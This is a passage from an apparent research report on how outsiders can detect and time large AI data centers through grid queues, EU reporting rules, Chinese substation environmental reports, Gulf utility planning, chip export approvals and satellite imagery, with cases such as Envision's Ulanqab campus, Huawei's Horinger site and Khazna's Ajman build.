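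The grid waiting list does not name the customers on it. An outsider who saved successive versions could still notice if one area gained a single request and 100 MW, because most businesses on the list want far less. But that request could also come from a battery or a factory switching from gas to electricity. A developer that already had a contract for the power would not be on the list, so it could fill an existing building with AI chips without any change in the list.

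National planning rules narrow the search for the largest sites. The Dutch government temporarily banned new "hyperscale" data centers in February 2022, then in 2024 permanently restricted them to designated parts of two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon. The 2024 restriction covers data centers that occupy more than 10 hectares and have a connection of at least 70 MW.

A data center counts as hyperscale only if it exceeds both limits, so the 100 MW AI site might avoid the restriction. Koopmanschap and Barten noted that a 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. At that density, 100 MW would need about 2 hectares. Cooling equipment, a substation and roads would take more land, but the whole site could stay below 10 hectares. The rule suits an older kind of data center that spreads its servers over a larger area, and someone who searched only the two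 designated municipalities could miss a large AI cluster elsewhere.

Such a site would still need local permission, and Dutch authorities publish notices of permit applications and zoning changes. As in Ireland, these notices are more likely than the grid records to reveal the project before construction.

### The European Union's reporting duty

EU law, which applies in Ireland and the Netherlands but not Britain, already requires something close to a register of data centers. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, the owner or operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report on it every year. That threshold, about 340 H100s by the conversion used earlier, is far below those that American utilities use for large loads. Data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt.

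The reports go into a European database, in some countries through a national one. They cover:

- the data center's name, owner, operator, municipality and starting date
- its floor area and installed IT power
- the year's consumption of electricity, water and renewable energy
- cooling temperatures and reused waste heat
- data traffic and the capacity of servers and storage

The IT power is particularly useful because analysts do not have to guess how much of a site's electricity goes to cooling. The owner's name and the location would help them add up one company's sites. But Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which contains the detailed rules, treats information about individual data centers as confidential and allows publication only in aggregate, by country and for the EU as a whole. The European Commission and national authorities can see the individual reports.

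Even they would get no early warning, because the duty applies only to data centers in operation and the rules do not require developers to forecast a planned site's consumption. Each report covers one calendar year and is due by May 15 of the next. If the 100 MW site started on January 1, 2027, its first report would be due more than 16 months later, in May 2028. If it started on December 31, 2027, the delay would still be four and a half months.

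The database is therefore more useful as an inventory. An authority could compare it with connection contracts to find sites that failed to report or whose IT power has grown well beyond the original plan.

### What is open, partial and closed

The last column applies the test only to grid records and EU reports. Planning files would probably give at least a year's warning in all three countries if the developer built a new site, and much less if it moved into an existing building.

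| System | Open | Partial | Closed | Warning of a 100 MW AI site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Connection rules, constrained areas | National estimates of future demand | Individual applications and contracts | None for a particular site |
| Britain | Queue totals, data centers by size | Names of Gate 2 applicants that consented | Other applicants, and any full list of running sites | Several years if listed, otherwise none |
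| Netherlands | Map of spare capacity | Waiting lists by area | Customers' names and purposes | A possible hint from a jump in one area |
| EU reporting duty | National and EU totals | | Reports on individual data centers | None, because reports follow the start by 4 to 17 months |

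## China: planning records in a state-owned grid

An outsider can learn more about some individual data centers in China than about most in Ireland or Britain. China has no public queue of connection requests, but local environment bureaus post reports on new substations that can give a data center's expected load, transformers and coordinates. Yet Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of the size of one of China's largest AI data centers relied mostly on satellite images and chip sales.

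State companies own nearly all of the grid. State Grid runs it in most provinces and China Southern Power Grid in five southern ones. Inner Mongolia Power Group, which belongs to the regional government, serves western Inner Mongolia, where several of the largest AI sites are. Some government agencies know about every large data center years ahead, but the grid companies may not, even though they are state-owned.

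### Who plans the load

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and its local counterparts approve or register investment projects and draw up five-year plans. The industry ministry and regional communications administrations also oversee data centers. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025, in the journal *Engineering*) reports that project approval frequently comes before grid planning, so a grid company typically gets involved only when the developer wants to connect. The company then relies on the demand that the developer declares, without details such as the number of racks or the cooling design.

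The article is a perspective piece and gives no cases or counts to support this account. But records from Datong, in Shanxi province, fit it well, because a data center's plans there were apparently ahead of the grid's. In March 2026, a company in Datong reported plans to expand the power supply of its Taihang computing center. According to Huoshanyun's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2026), the permanent supply will come over 21.5 km of line from a 500 kV station that did not yet exist. Until that station is built, the project's new substation will tap an existing line 0.5 km away.

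National policy also influences where the load goes. Under the "East Data, West Computing" program, less-developed inland regions store and process data for the rest of the country. Inner Mongolia is one of the program's eight national computing hubs, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026). The hubs' locations help narrow a search for new data centers, but many sites remain. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and hyperscale data centers in China in 2023, a year into the program.

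Inner Mongolia's siting policy narrows the search further. The regional government's *Opinions on Supporting the Green Computing Industry in the Horinger Cluster* (2024) direct new data centers with at least 3,000 standard racks to two areas, the Horinger New Area near Hohhot and a big-data park in Jining, part of the city of Ulanqab. Chinese planners count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the threshold is about 7.5 MW. Projects elsewhere lose access to the region's support. The *Opinions* also direct officials to coordinate computing plans with grid plans and to build the grid somewhat ahead of demand, which suggests that they had not always done so.

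### Which documents the public can see

The table lists the main records for a data center that connects at high voltage.

| Record | What it contains | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plans and hub policies | Regional goals and preferred locations | Open, but customers' names are rare |
| Project filing | Name, owner and project code | Partial |
| Site design approval | Buildings and sometimes a substation | Local news may report it |
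| Energy-saving review | Expected annual energy use | Varies by province |
| Environmental report on the substation | Location, transformers and sometimes load | Usually open, at least briefly |
| Connection application | Declared demand | Closed |
| Tenders | Equipment and contractors | Mostly open for state buyers, often closed for private ones |
| Meter readings | Actual consumption | Closed |

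Tenders are of limited use here because large data-center companies often build their own substations. The grid company's tender may then cover only the work at its own end of the line, and a private developer can often buy its transformers without a public tender.

Local publicity fills some of the gaps. In November 2024, a planning committee in Horinger approved the design of a computing center for Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) gave the floor area and mentioned four data-center buildings and a 110 kV substation. State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary also named a customer when it announced a 220 kV substation for Huawei's new research campus in December 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New substation to power Huawei's flagship R&D center in Shanghai* (2024).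 The substation was ready by then, so the announcement gave little warning.

Access from abroad has become less reliable. Company-registration services such as Qichacha, which help trace who owns a local subsidiary, have blocked many foreign users. In 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, cut off foreign subscribers from some of its collections. Some local government websites also reject visitors from abroad, so foreign analysts may be unable to read documents that are public in China.

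### What a substation report can reveal

The best example is an AI campus in Ulanqab that belongs to Envision, a Chinese energy company. Envision's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (建设项目环境影响报告表, 2025) covers only the substation, but it explains why the campus needs one. The whole campus will need about 480 MW. The first phase, of 160 MW, should start in 2026, and the second, of 320 MW, in 2027. The report also gives the site's coordinates and a contact's name and telephone number.

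The substation will have two 160 MVA transformers at first and a third later. At the power factor of 0.95 used earlier, one transformer could carry 152 MW, so the second is almost a full backup for the first phase. Three transformers could supply 456 MW with no spare, or 304 MW with one kept as a spare. The second phase will therefore probably need another substation, and a second report could give early warning of it. The transformers stand outdoors, so a satellite image could show how many Envision has installed.

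Two of the substation's three lines lead to the grid, and the third leads to a renewable-energy station. If that station supplies the campus directly, the grid company's meter may show only part of the load.

The campus is on land that the local plan assigns to equipment manufacturing, next to a factory where Envision makes wind turbines. Someone who saw only an image of the construction might well take it for an extension of the factory.

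Envision filed the project with local officials on January 26, 2025. The environmental report is dated December 2025 and went online in February 2026. When it was written, Envision had not started building the first phase. By August 8, 2026, Envision had finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). If this is the same project, as seems likely, local officials had about 18 months' notice of completion from the filing, and the public had about six months' notice from the online report.

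Later documents repeat the project code from the filing, and the first four digits normally give the year and month of filing. Envision's code begins with 2501, for January 2025. Read the same way, China Unicom's code indicates that it filed for a data-center substation in Chongqing in August 2023, 26 months before the city posted the environmental report, according to the Chongqing Liangjiang environment bureau's *Notice of Environmental Reports Accepted for Review* (2025). The digits are not always reliable. Huoshanyun's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2025), an earlier report on the Taihang center, is dated March 2025 but has a code that begins with 2510, which would mean October 2025.

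That earlier report led to an approval that would be even more useful to an image analyst. The *Approval of the Taihang Computing Center's 220 kV Project* (2025), issued by Datong's environment bureau on May 7, describes three 150 MVA transformers, two for normal use and one spare. The two working transformers can carry about 285 MW. The whole substation is indoors, and even a photograph taken before the roof went on would not show which transformer was the spare. The approval also describes two power lines, 10.4 and 35.3 km long, with 128 towers in total. It names the customer as Huoshanyun (Datong) Technology. *Huoshan* means "volcano", which suggests a link to Volcano Engine.

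Other reports disclose less. The public version of Zhongyun Zhigu's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2026), for another data center in Datong, leaves the coordinates and contact details blank. This hides little, since the report still names the industrial park. The short comment period may be a bigger problem. In Chongqing it lasted five working days, so an analyst would have to check hundreds of local websites every week to be sure of getting each report.

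### Horinger: an estimate without grid records

Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centers in the Horinger New Area. It held a groundbreaking ceremony there on October 8, 2023, and three days later China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported that the 398-hectare site would include data centers, substations and laboratories. The first AI building was running by June 11, 2025, 20 months after that public report.

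The site's future AI computing capacity was much harder to estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study that Epoch AI published on November 6. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In high-resolution images, the North zone's buildings have few or no cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips, though an estimate based on floor area would have included them.

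Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in the West zone and two in the South. It estimated from the cooling units that the buildings could support 286 MW of IT power, then reduced the figure to 216 MW by applying the rack occupancy reported for the whole New Area, about 76 percent. Three of the four buildings were running by August, with an estimated 170 MW.

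Epoch AI identified the running buildings from small details in the images. Water vapor hung over some cooling towers, and cars were parked outside one building. Some of the cooling fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns while the satellite is taking the picture.

Epoch AI derived the number of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. It concluded that the running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

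| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| When did construction start? | Official ceremony and images |
| How much power can the buildings use? | Cooling equipment in images |
| How full are the racks? | A reported average for the New Area |
| Are the buildings running? | Vapor, fans and cars in images |
| Are they for AI? | Cooling equipment and Huawei's documents about its servers |
| Which chips do they hold? | Estimated sales and Huawei's disclosures |
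| When will the fourth building start? | A local government announcement and images |

None of this evidence is a grid record, though the last row comes closest. Around September 23, 2026, the local government announced that Huawei had completed an acceptance filing for the fourth building. Epoch AI allowed another three months for installing servers and expects the building to start operating in December. The announcement was useful confirmation, but an August image had already shown that construction was almost finished.

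A substation report like Envision's would have helped with the power estimate, because it might have given the planned load directly. Huawei has filed such reports for Gui'an, in the southwestern province of Guizhou. Huawei Cloud's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2024) covers a 220 kV substation for its data center there, and a second report was under review in March 2025 (Huawei Cloud, 2025). No comparable report for Horinger is easy to find. The grid company may have built the substations there, or the report may be under another name or no longer online.

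Even if a site's power load were known exactly, its computing capacity would remain uncertain. At the usual conversion of 1.45 kW of IT power per H100, 170 MW would be the equivalent of 117,000 H100s. That is 44 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power. The conversion therefore overestimates the computing capacity of a Chinese site with domestic chips, while for sites with newer Nvidia chips it gives a lower bound.

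The gap may widen. Epoch AI projects that a building under construction at Horinger will add 135 MW in early 2028 but only as much computing capacity as 37,000 H100s. The usual conversion from megawatts would give 93,000 H100s.

Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. For the one in Ulanqab, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) again relies on images and chip data, and says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance. A grid company would normally know who signed the supply contract, although that could be the landlord, VNET, rather than the company using the chips.

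### What the state itself knows

Parts of the Chinese state hold the project filing and declared demand for any large site on the grid, and a state company meters its electricity use. A foreign analyst may have only the environmental report, if there is one. The government can therefore know much more than outsiders, and earlier, though no single agency necessarily has all of this information.

Wang and colleagues argue that China's central grid companies are well placed to keep a standard register of data centers, but few such schemes have succeeded there. Official energy statistics often put data centers in broad categories such as communications or commercial use. Where a data center shares a meter with offices or a factory, the grid company can't easily separate the data center's consumption from the rest. Other countries have similar problems. Published estimates of the world's data-center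 electricity use in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 terawatt-hours.

The article proposes "grid-informed registration", which would make a data center identify itself when it applies for power. Each entry would have three parts:

- a technical description, with the rated IT power, cooling type, backup arrangements, number of racks and floor area
- a standard label for the building, such as a dedicated data center or one inside a mixed-use building
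- a direct link to the site's electricity meter

The meter link is the main advance over the European Union's reports, which owners submit after the year ends. It would let officials compare declared IT power with actual consumption each month. Wang and colleagues want the register for energy statistics and for shifting demand to times when power is plentiful, but a government that had to declare its large connections under a treaty could use the same entries.

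For existing sites that nobody has registered, the paper suggests using AI to look for the steady, round-the-clock demand typical of a data center. It cites studies in which such programs told data centers from other buildings with more than 85 to 90 percent accuracy. In a national search, that accuracy could still produce mostly false alarms. If one meter in 1,000 belongs to a data center and the program is right 90 percent of the time for both data centers and other customers, it would flag about 101 meters in every 1,000, and only about one of them would be a data center. The method is better suited to checking a short list of suspected sites. It also matters less for the largest AI sites, because a grid company can hardly overlook a customer that uses 200 MW.

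The government can also inspect sites that are already running. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2026) ordered energy-saving inspections that cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 MW. The order refers to attached lists of the sites.

### Could a priority project stay out of the records?

Local governments and companies in China have good reasons to publicize data centers, because officials compete for investment and developers need permits. Inner Mongolia also offers renewable-energy allocations to AI computing centers that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10,000 petaflops (roughly 10,000 H100s if officials measure 16-bit operations). A developer that wants an allocation has to tell the authorities how large its project is, and may be tempted to exaggerate. The records from Ulanqab, Datong and Gui'an show that even major companies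 disclose a lot under these conditions. Between them, the sites are in the territories of all three grid companies.

But these records are public because nobody decided to withhold them. The firm that prepared the Gui'an report certifies in it that the information involves no state secrets. This implies that a project that did involve state secrets would go through a different procedure, and China's environmental assessment law does make exceptions for secrecy. A military AI cluster, or a commercial one that the government wanted to hide from other countries, might never appear on a local website. The published reports cannot show how often this happens.

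TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) cites people familiar with the plan rather than a planning document. Based on Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building, which should use the same type of chip, the cluster would need about 284 MW of IT power, or 340 to 400 MW with cooling and losses. That is more than the Taihang center's two working transformers could carry, so DeepSeek's site almost certainly needs a large substation, which would normally require an environmental report. The report may be under a local subsidiary's name, or DeepSeek may not have filed it yet, so its absence from the news is only weak evidence of secrecy.

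Omitting the paperwork for a secret site on the grid would not hide its substation and power lines, and the site's load could force the grid company to strengthen the network nearby. An analyst might notice a new 500 kV station with no obvious customer, although new wind and solar farms need such stations too. Once an image revealed the data center, the missing report would be a reason to look more closely, but only if comparable sites nearly always had reports.

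Researchers could test that by taking the Chinese data centers that Epoch AI identified from images and company news, searching for a substation report for each, and recording whether it gave the load and how long before operation it appeared. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. An unexplained missing report would be informative if most of the sites had reports. If only a few did, it would mean very little, and analysts would still have to depend mainly on images.

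## The Gulf states and other systems run by a single utility

In China, local bureaus post reports on individual substations even though the state owns the grid. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia also plan their grids through state-controlled companies, but comparable reports for single customers are hard to find there. Outsiders have learned about the Gulf's largest AI data centers mainly from developers' announcements, satellite images and American export policy.

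### Why a single buyer leaves fewer records

American power companies compete to connect their plants, so the grid operator has to show that it treats them equally. The public queue of power plants exists largely for that reason. In a single-buyer system, one state company decides how much capacity it needs, invites bids to build it and buys the output, so it has no rival applicants to put in a queue.

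The customer's side is just as private. According to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide to the UAE, data centers sign long-term power contracts with the state buyer. The UAE does not generally require public hearings for power plants, transmission lines or customers' substations. Developers need an environmental assessment, but opponents have no general right to contest it at a hearing. Entergy's Louisiana application, by contrast, became public because a regulator had to approve the gas plants.

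Much of the planning also happens within the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the UAE's largest AI project. A developer like this has little need for the front companies and non-disclosure agreements that Meta used in the United States.

Gulf governments should learn about a data center's load even if it generates its own power on site. Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, explain that Gulf rules generally bar companies from buying power directly from an independent plant. A data center must use the state supplier or its own plant, and in Abu Dhabi its own plant needs a "self-supply" license.

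### Who plans the supply

| Area | Main planners | Network company | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | EWEC, regulated by the Department of Energy | TAQA | Capacity forecasts and power-plant tenders |
| Northern emirates | EtihadWE | EtihadWE | Tariffs and some project announcements |
| Saudi Arabia | Ministry of Energy and the state power buyer, SPPC | National Grid SA, part of Saudi Energy | National totals and power-plant tenders |

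EWEC publishes the most useful forecast, an annual Statement of Future Capacity Requirements that recommends how much generating capacity Abu Dhabi should add. The edition described in MEED's *Abu Dhabi to quit gas-fired generation by 2050* (2024) covered the period to 2037. One edition called for 2.6 GW of quick-starting gas plants by 2027 and 2.5 GW of more efficient ones by 2028, according to an EWEC statement carried by Zawya, a business-news site.

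Tenders then turn these needs into named projects. MEED's *Large-scale IPPs drive UAE power market* (2026) lists the 2.5 GW Taweelah C plant, which matches the second requirement, and a 1.5 GW quick-starting plant at Madinat Zayed. EWEC had also received four bids for a 3.3 GW plant at Al Nouf. An outsider can follow these plants for years without learning which customers will use the power.

Forecasts of data-center demand do not fill the gap. Hundt and colleagues cite a Wood Mackenzie estimate from March 2026 that UAE data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 2 percent of the country's electricity, and will use just over 6 TWh in 2030. One 1 GW cluster running at full power all year would use 8.8 TWh, so the forecast is too low for the country's best-known AI project to be running at full capacity by 2030. Hundt and colleagues say, however, that demand could grow much faster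 than forecast.

Saudi Arabia has planning records that could give early warning. National Grid SA must submit five- and ten-year transmission plans to the electricity regulator, according to the Saudi chapter in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026). The regulator's approval serves as the study permit for every project in the plan. PJM publishes planning slides showing similar projects online, but the Saudi procedure involves only the company and the regulator. The regulator also has a separate tariff for cloud computing, so the utility can probably identify many of its data-center customers from their bills.

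The public mostly gets national totals. Saudi Energy sold a record 349 TWh in 2025, 8 percent more than the year before, and its peak load was 77 GW, according to the energy newsletter MEES. Sales rose by about 26 TWh, and a 100 MW data center could account for at most 0.9 TWh of that, too little to notice.

Information about power-plant tenders can also be informal. MEED's *Saudi Arabia prepares to tender 9GW of thermal capacity* (2025) relied on industry sources for the total and possible sites. Developers disclose more about their computing plans. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, plans 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 and 6.4 GW by 2034, but these ambitions are more like the early requests in Texas than signed contracts.

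### Ajman: an announced date and what the images showed

Khazna, G42's data-center company, is building a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, one of the northern emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. If those figures refer to IT power, the site could run about 69,000 H100s.

The local utility, EtihadWE, must have discussed such a large load before construction, but the first clear public sign was on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with Khazna's announcements:

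| Date | Visible in images | Announced by Khazna |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two construction clearings with equipment | Nothing yet |
| October 14–15, 2024 | Site perimeter and an early road | Construction has begun; running by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 3, 2025 | Foundations still incomplete | |
| April 21, 2025 | | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 |
| August 22, 2025 | Steel frame nearly complete | |
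| November 13, 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

The clearing was visible five months before the announcement, but nothing in the May image identified it as a data center. The announcement gave its purpose, size and electricity supplier. EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024) repeated Khazna's schedule and added a quotation from the utility's chief executive. It was good evidence that EtihadWE had agreed to supply the site, but not independent evidence of the start date.

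The schedule was also inconsistent. Khazna promised to finish in 15 months, which would be January 2026 counting from the announcement, but also to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Perhaps it counted from the start of site work in May 2024, which would give August 2025.

The steelwork claim is harder to explain. Large parts of the foundations were missing in the April 3 image. Khazna could have made some progress in the 18 days between that image and the claim, but the frame still looked unfinished in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If the phrase had its ordinary meaning, the claim was at least four months early.

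MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported both the steelwork claim and the new date of December 2026, which was more than a year later than the previous one. The new date is more believable, because data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and December 2026 is 31 months after the first image of site work.

Grid records could have helped here if EtihadWE had published the date it expected to energize the substation. An outsider had to estimate that date from the building instead.

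### The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE and the United States announced a much larger project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5 GW campus that would start with a 1 GW data center. G42 is building this first phase, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* reported that none of the project was running by November 23, 2026. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to start in December, with 200 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 253,000 H100s. It projected that the project would reach its full 1 GW in January 2028. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) had reported that the first phase should open before the end of the year.

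The evidence for the December date is old. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image, from November 16, 2025, shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of more. Epoch AI reasoned that the two buildings were then three to six months behind Ajman but progressing faster, so the estimate depends partly on Ajman meeting its own revised date.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, later phases of the campus will probably go to several sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, some of the load could move into other utilities' territories, where a forecast for Abu Dhabi alone would miss it. An underground data center would still need power and a way to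 release heat, but analysts could not measure the building.

Even the first site's location was not public until April this year, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of it. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base.

### Power plants announced before the campus

Two large power projects preceded the campus announcement. In January 2025, EWEC and the renewable-energy company Masdar announced a $6 billion solar and battery project that should supply 1 GW around the clock. The country's leaders linked the project to AI, according to MEED's *UAE data centre policy highlights AI-energy nexus*. In April, EWEC signed a 24-year contract for power from Al Dhafra, a new 1 GW gas plant. When TAQA, the plant's owner, completed the financing, Sustainability ME News reported that the plant is meant to supply data centers.

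Together these two projects could supply 2 GW, enough for Stargate UAE, whose 1 GW of IT power would need about 1.2 to 1.4 GW with cooling and losses. But both feed the public grid, and neither contract shows how much of their power is for the campus. In a statement on Zawya, TAQA and EWEC said only that TAQA would build grid infrastructure to connect the new generation to "new sources of energy demand".

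The gas plant's name would not have narrowed the search for the campus much, because Al Dhafra is also the name of a large region that contains the country's nuclear plant.

Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025) reported that the energy minister called the growth in demand from data centers "overwhelming" in late May 2025. The size of the full campus helps explain why. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that it could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE does now. Running 5 GW all year would use 44 TWh, about a quarter of the 173 TWh the country used in 2025.

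### What chip exports disclose

The campus needs American permission to import its chips. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips. The negotiations have revealed the chips' likely owner, their maker and their main user, which grid records almost never show.

It also has some idea of the number. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both may acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Using the earlier figures for Nvidia's GB200 system, 100,000 chips need about 209 MW of IT power, close to the capacity of the first two buildings. At that rate, filling 1 GW would take nearly five years, whereas Epoch AI projects 13 months between the first 200 MW and the full cluster. Newer chips that use more power would shorten the time needed, and American companies may be able to import more chips under separate permissions.

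Approvals also roughly indicate the earliest date computing could start, because the chips must arrive first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By the same calculation, G42's allotment would need at least 73 MW of IT power, a little over a third of the first 200 MW. Someone who knew only the building's grid connection would have overestimated the computing this approval allowed.

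The United States normally keeps individual export licenses confidential, so outsiders depend on announcements and leaks. An approval may not identify the building that will hold the chips. It also would not cover chips from China, whereas grid connection records do not depend on where the chips were made.

### When images are unavailable

Satellite images are the main independent check on Gulf projects, but companies and governments can withhold them. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that on March 6, 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, which it later extended to 14 days. A two-week delay matters little when tracking a building that takes two years to construct. But from April, American companies withheld images altogether at their government's request, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch,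 2026).

Planet restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described a New York Times report of new pressure on the companies. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images remained available during the spring restrictions. Their 10-meter resolution was enough to show the outline of the Ajman site in 2024 but is too coarse to count cooling fans or transformers.

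### Malaysia and Georgia

Tenaga Nasional, the main utility in Peninsular Malaysia, is structured like the Gulf utilities. It owns the grid and many of the power plants, and the single buyer of electricity is a separate unit within the company. Government-linked funds hold large stakes in Tenaga. Yet it regularly tells investors how many data centers have signed supply agreements, what their total maximum demand is, how much of that demand it has connected, and how much power they are using. At the end of 2024, the agreements totaled nearly 6 GW, many times the actual load.

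These totals omit site names and locations, but readers can use them to track the gap between contracted and running load, which is not possible with Saudi Energy's national totals.

Georgia Power, a vertically integrated utility, serves most of Georgia. It must file a long-term plan with the state's Public Service Commission every three years and defend it at public hearings, where other parties can question its witnesses. In October 2023, before its next plan was due, it asked for new power plants. To justify them, it had to disclose that it now expected demand to grow by about 6,600 MW by the winter of 2030–31, compared with about 400 MW in its plan from the year before.

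Georgia Power also files regular reports on its large-load projects, and the commission reviews contracts with customers above 100 MW. The public versions leave out names and other commercial details. In December 2025 the commission approved almost 10 GW of new capacity, after its staff publicly questioned how much of the expected demand would arrive. An EWEC tender shows the planned supply, but outsiders see no comparable debate about the demand it is meant to meet.

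### Public hearings matter more than ownership

State ownership does not explain the differences well. In Memphis, the city-owned utility published far more about xAI's power supply than the federally owned TVA did, probably because of local pressure.

A stock-market listing encourages a utility to disclose data center demand when that demand matters to investors, which is why Tenaga and Dominion report contract totals. Saudi Energy and Dubai's utility are also listed, but their governments own most of each and neither publishes the same detail, so a listing alone is evidently not enough. Even Tenaga has no reason to tell investors about each substation.

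Borrowing from outside lenders reveals particular projects, usually late. MEED reported a $2.62 billion loan to Khazna from two Abu Dhabi banks for four data centers, including one in Ajman. TAQA borrowed about 85 percent of the cost of the Al Dhafra plant from a group that includes HSBC, Standard Chartered and two Chinese state banks. Those lenders would normally examine the power contract before committing money, so they may know more about the plant than the public does. But the buyer in that contract is EWEC, and the contract need not show how much power goes to any data center.

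Regulation has the strongest effect, but only when the utility has to justify its plans in public. The electricity regulators in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have wide powers, but they can review plans without letting outsiders challenge them. Georgia's commission makes the utility explain why it needs new plants, which makes its demand forecast public. This depends on the utility needing approval. If it already had enough spare capacity for a new data center, it could supply the site without having to justify new plants in public.

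## How much warning the records gave, compared across the cases

Warning time is the date on which a data center starts computing minus the date on which a record of it becomes visible to an outsider. The interval that developers and utilities usually quote is a different one, the wait from a request for power to energization. That wait can be a poor guide to warning time because the request may stay secret at first, and because the computing may start well before or after energization:

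warning time = connection wait − months of secrecy + months from energization to computing

The last term is negative when computing starts before the grid connection is energized. Suppose a developer waits 48 months for its connection, keeps the request secret for the first 12, and starts running its chips on gas turbines 18 months before energization. Outsiders get 48 − 12 − 18 = 18 months of warning.

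In Memphis, the utility disclosed xAI's grid connection request only 13 days before Colossus started. xAI received its first 150 MW from the grid within 300 days of that disclosure.

In Louisiana, by contrast, the warning should be longer than the wait for grid power. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* gives December 1, 2026 as the date the grid will be ready to serve a 1.8 GW load there, and January 2028 as the start of computing. If Meta's first meeting with Entergy in January 2024 counts as the request, the wait was about 34 months. The public knew nothing of the site for the first nine of those months, and the chips should start 13 months after the power is ready, which gives about 34 − 9 + 13 = 38 months of warning.

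### Where the four-year and seven-year waits come from

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives a national average wait of four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The wait runs from the developer's first request until the utility can deliver the contracted power. Lovely credits the average to a global outlook by the property-services firm JLL.

JLL published that outlook on January 6, 2026, under the headline *Global data center sector to nearly double to 200GW*. Facilities Management Advisor, a trade publication, reports the finding as an average of more than four years "in primary markets", the busiest ones. A later JLL report on North America gives the figure as four years or more "in many regions", according to GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026). Four years is therefore better read as a figure for crowded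 markets than as a national average.

The seven-year figure has a weaker basis. Majkut and colleagues give it as the longest wait in some US regions, while Lovely gives it as the average for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, and neither cites a source. The steps in Dominion's own timetable add up to between 3.75 and 4.5 years from the engineering contract to energization. A site could still wait seven years if, for example, it also needs a new transmission line.

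Some similar figures are for power plants. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that connecting a new power source to the US grid took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. In 2024, the median generation project above 20 MW waited 30 months for approval, then took another 35 to start operating. These delays can hold up a data center if the region lacks generating capacity, but they do not measure how long a data center waits for its own connection.

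### How long construction takes

Lovely estimates that building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets. The data firm Sightline Climate gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The fastest build Cleanview has measured is Stargate's data center in Abilene, Texas, where the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

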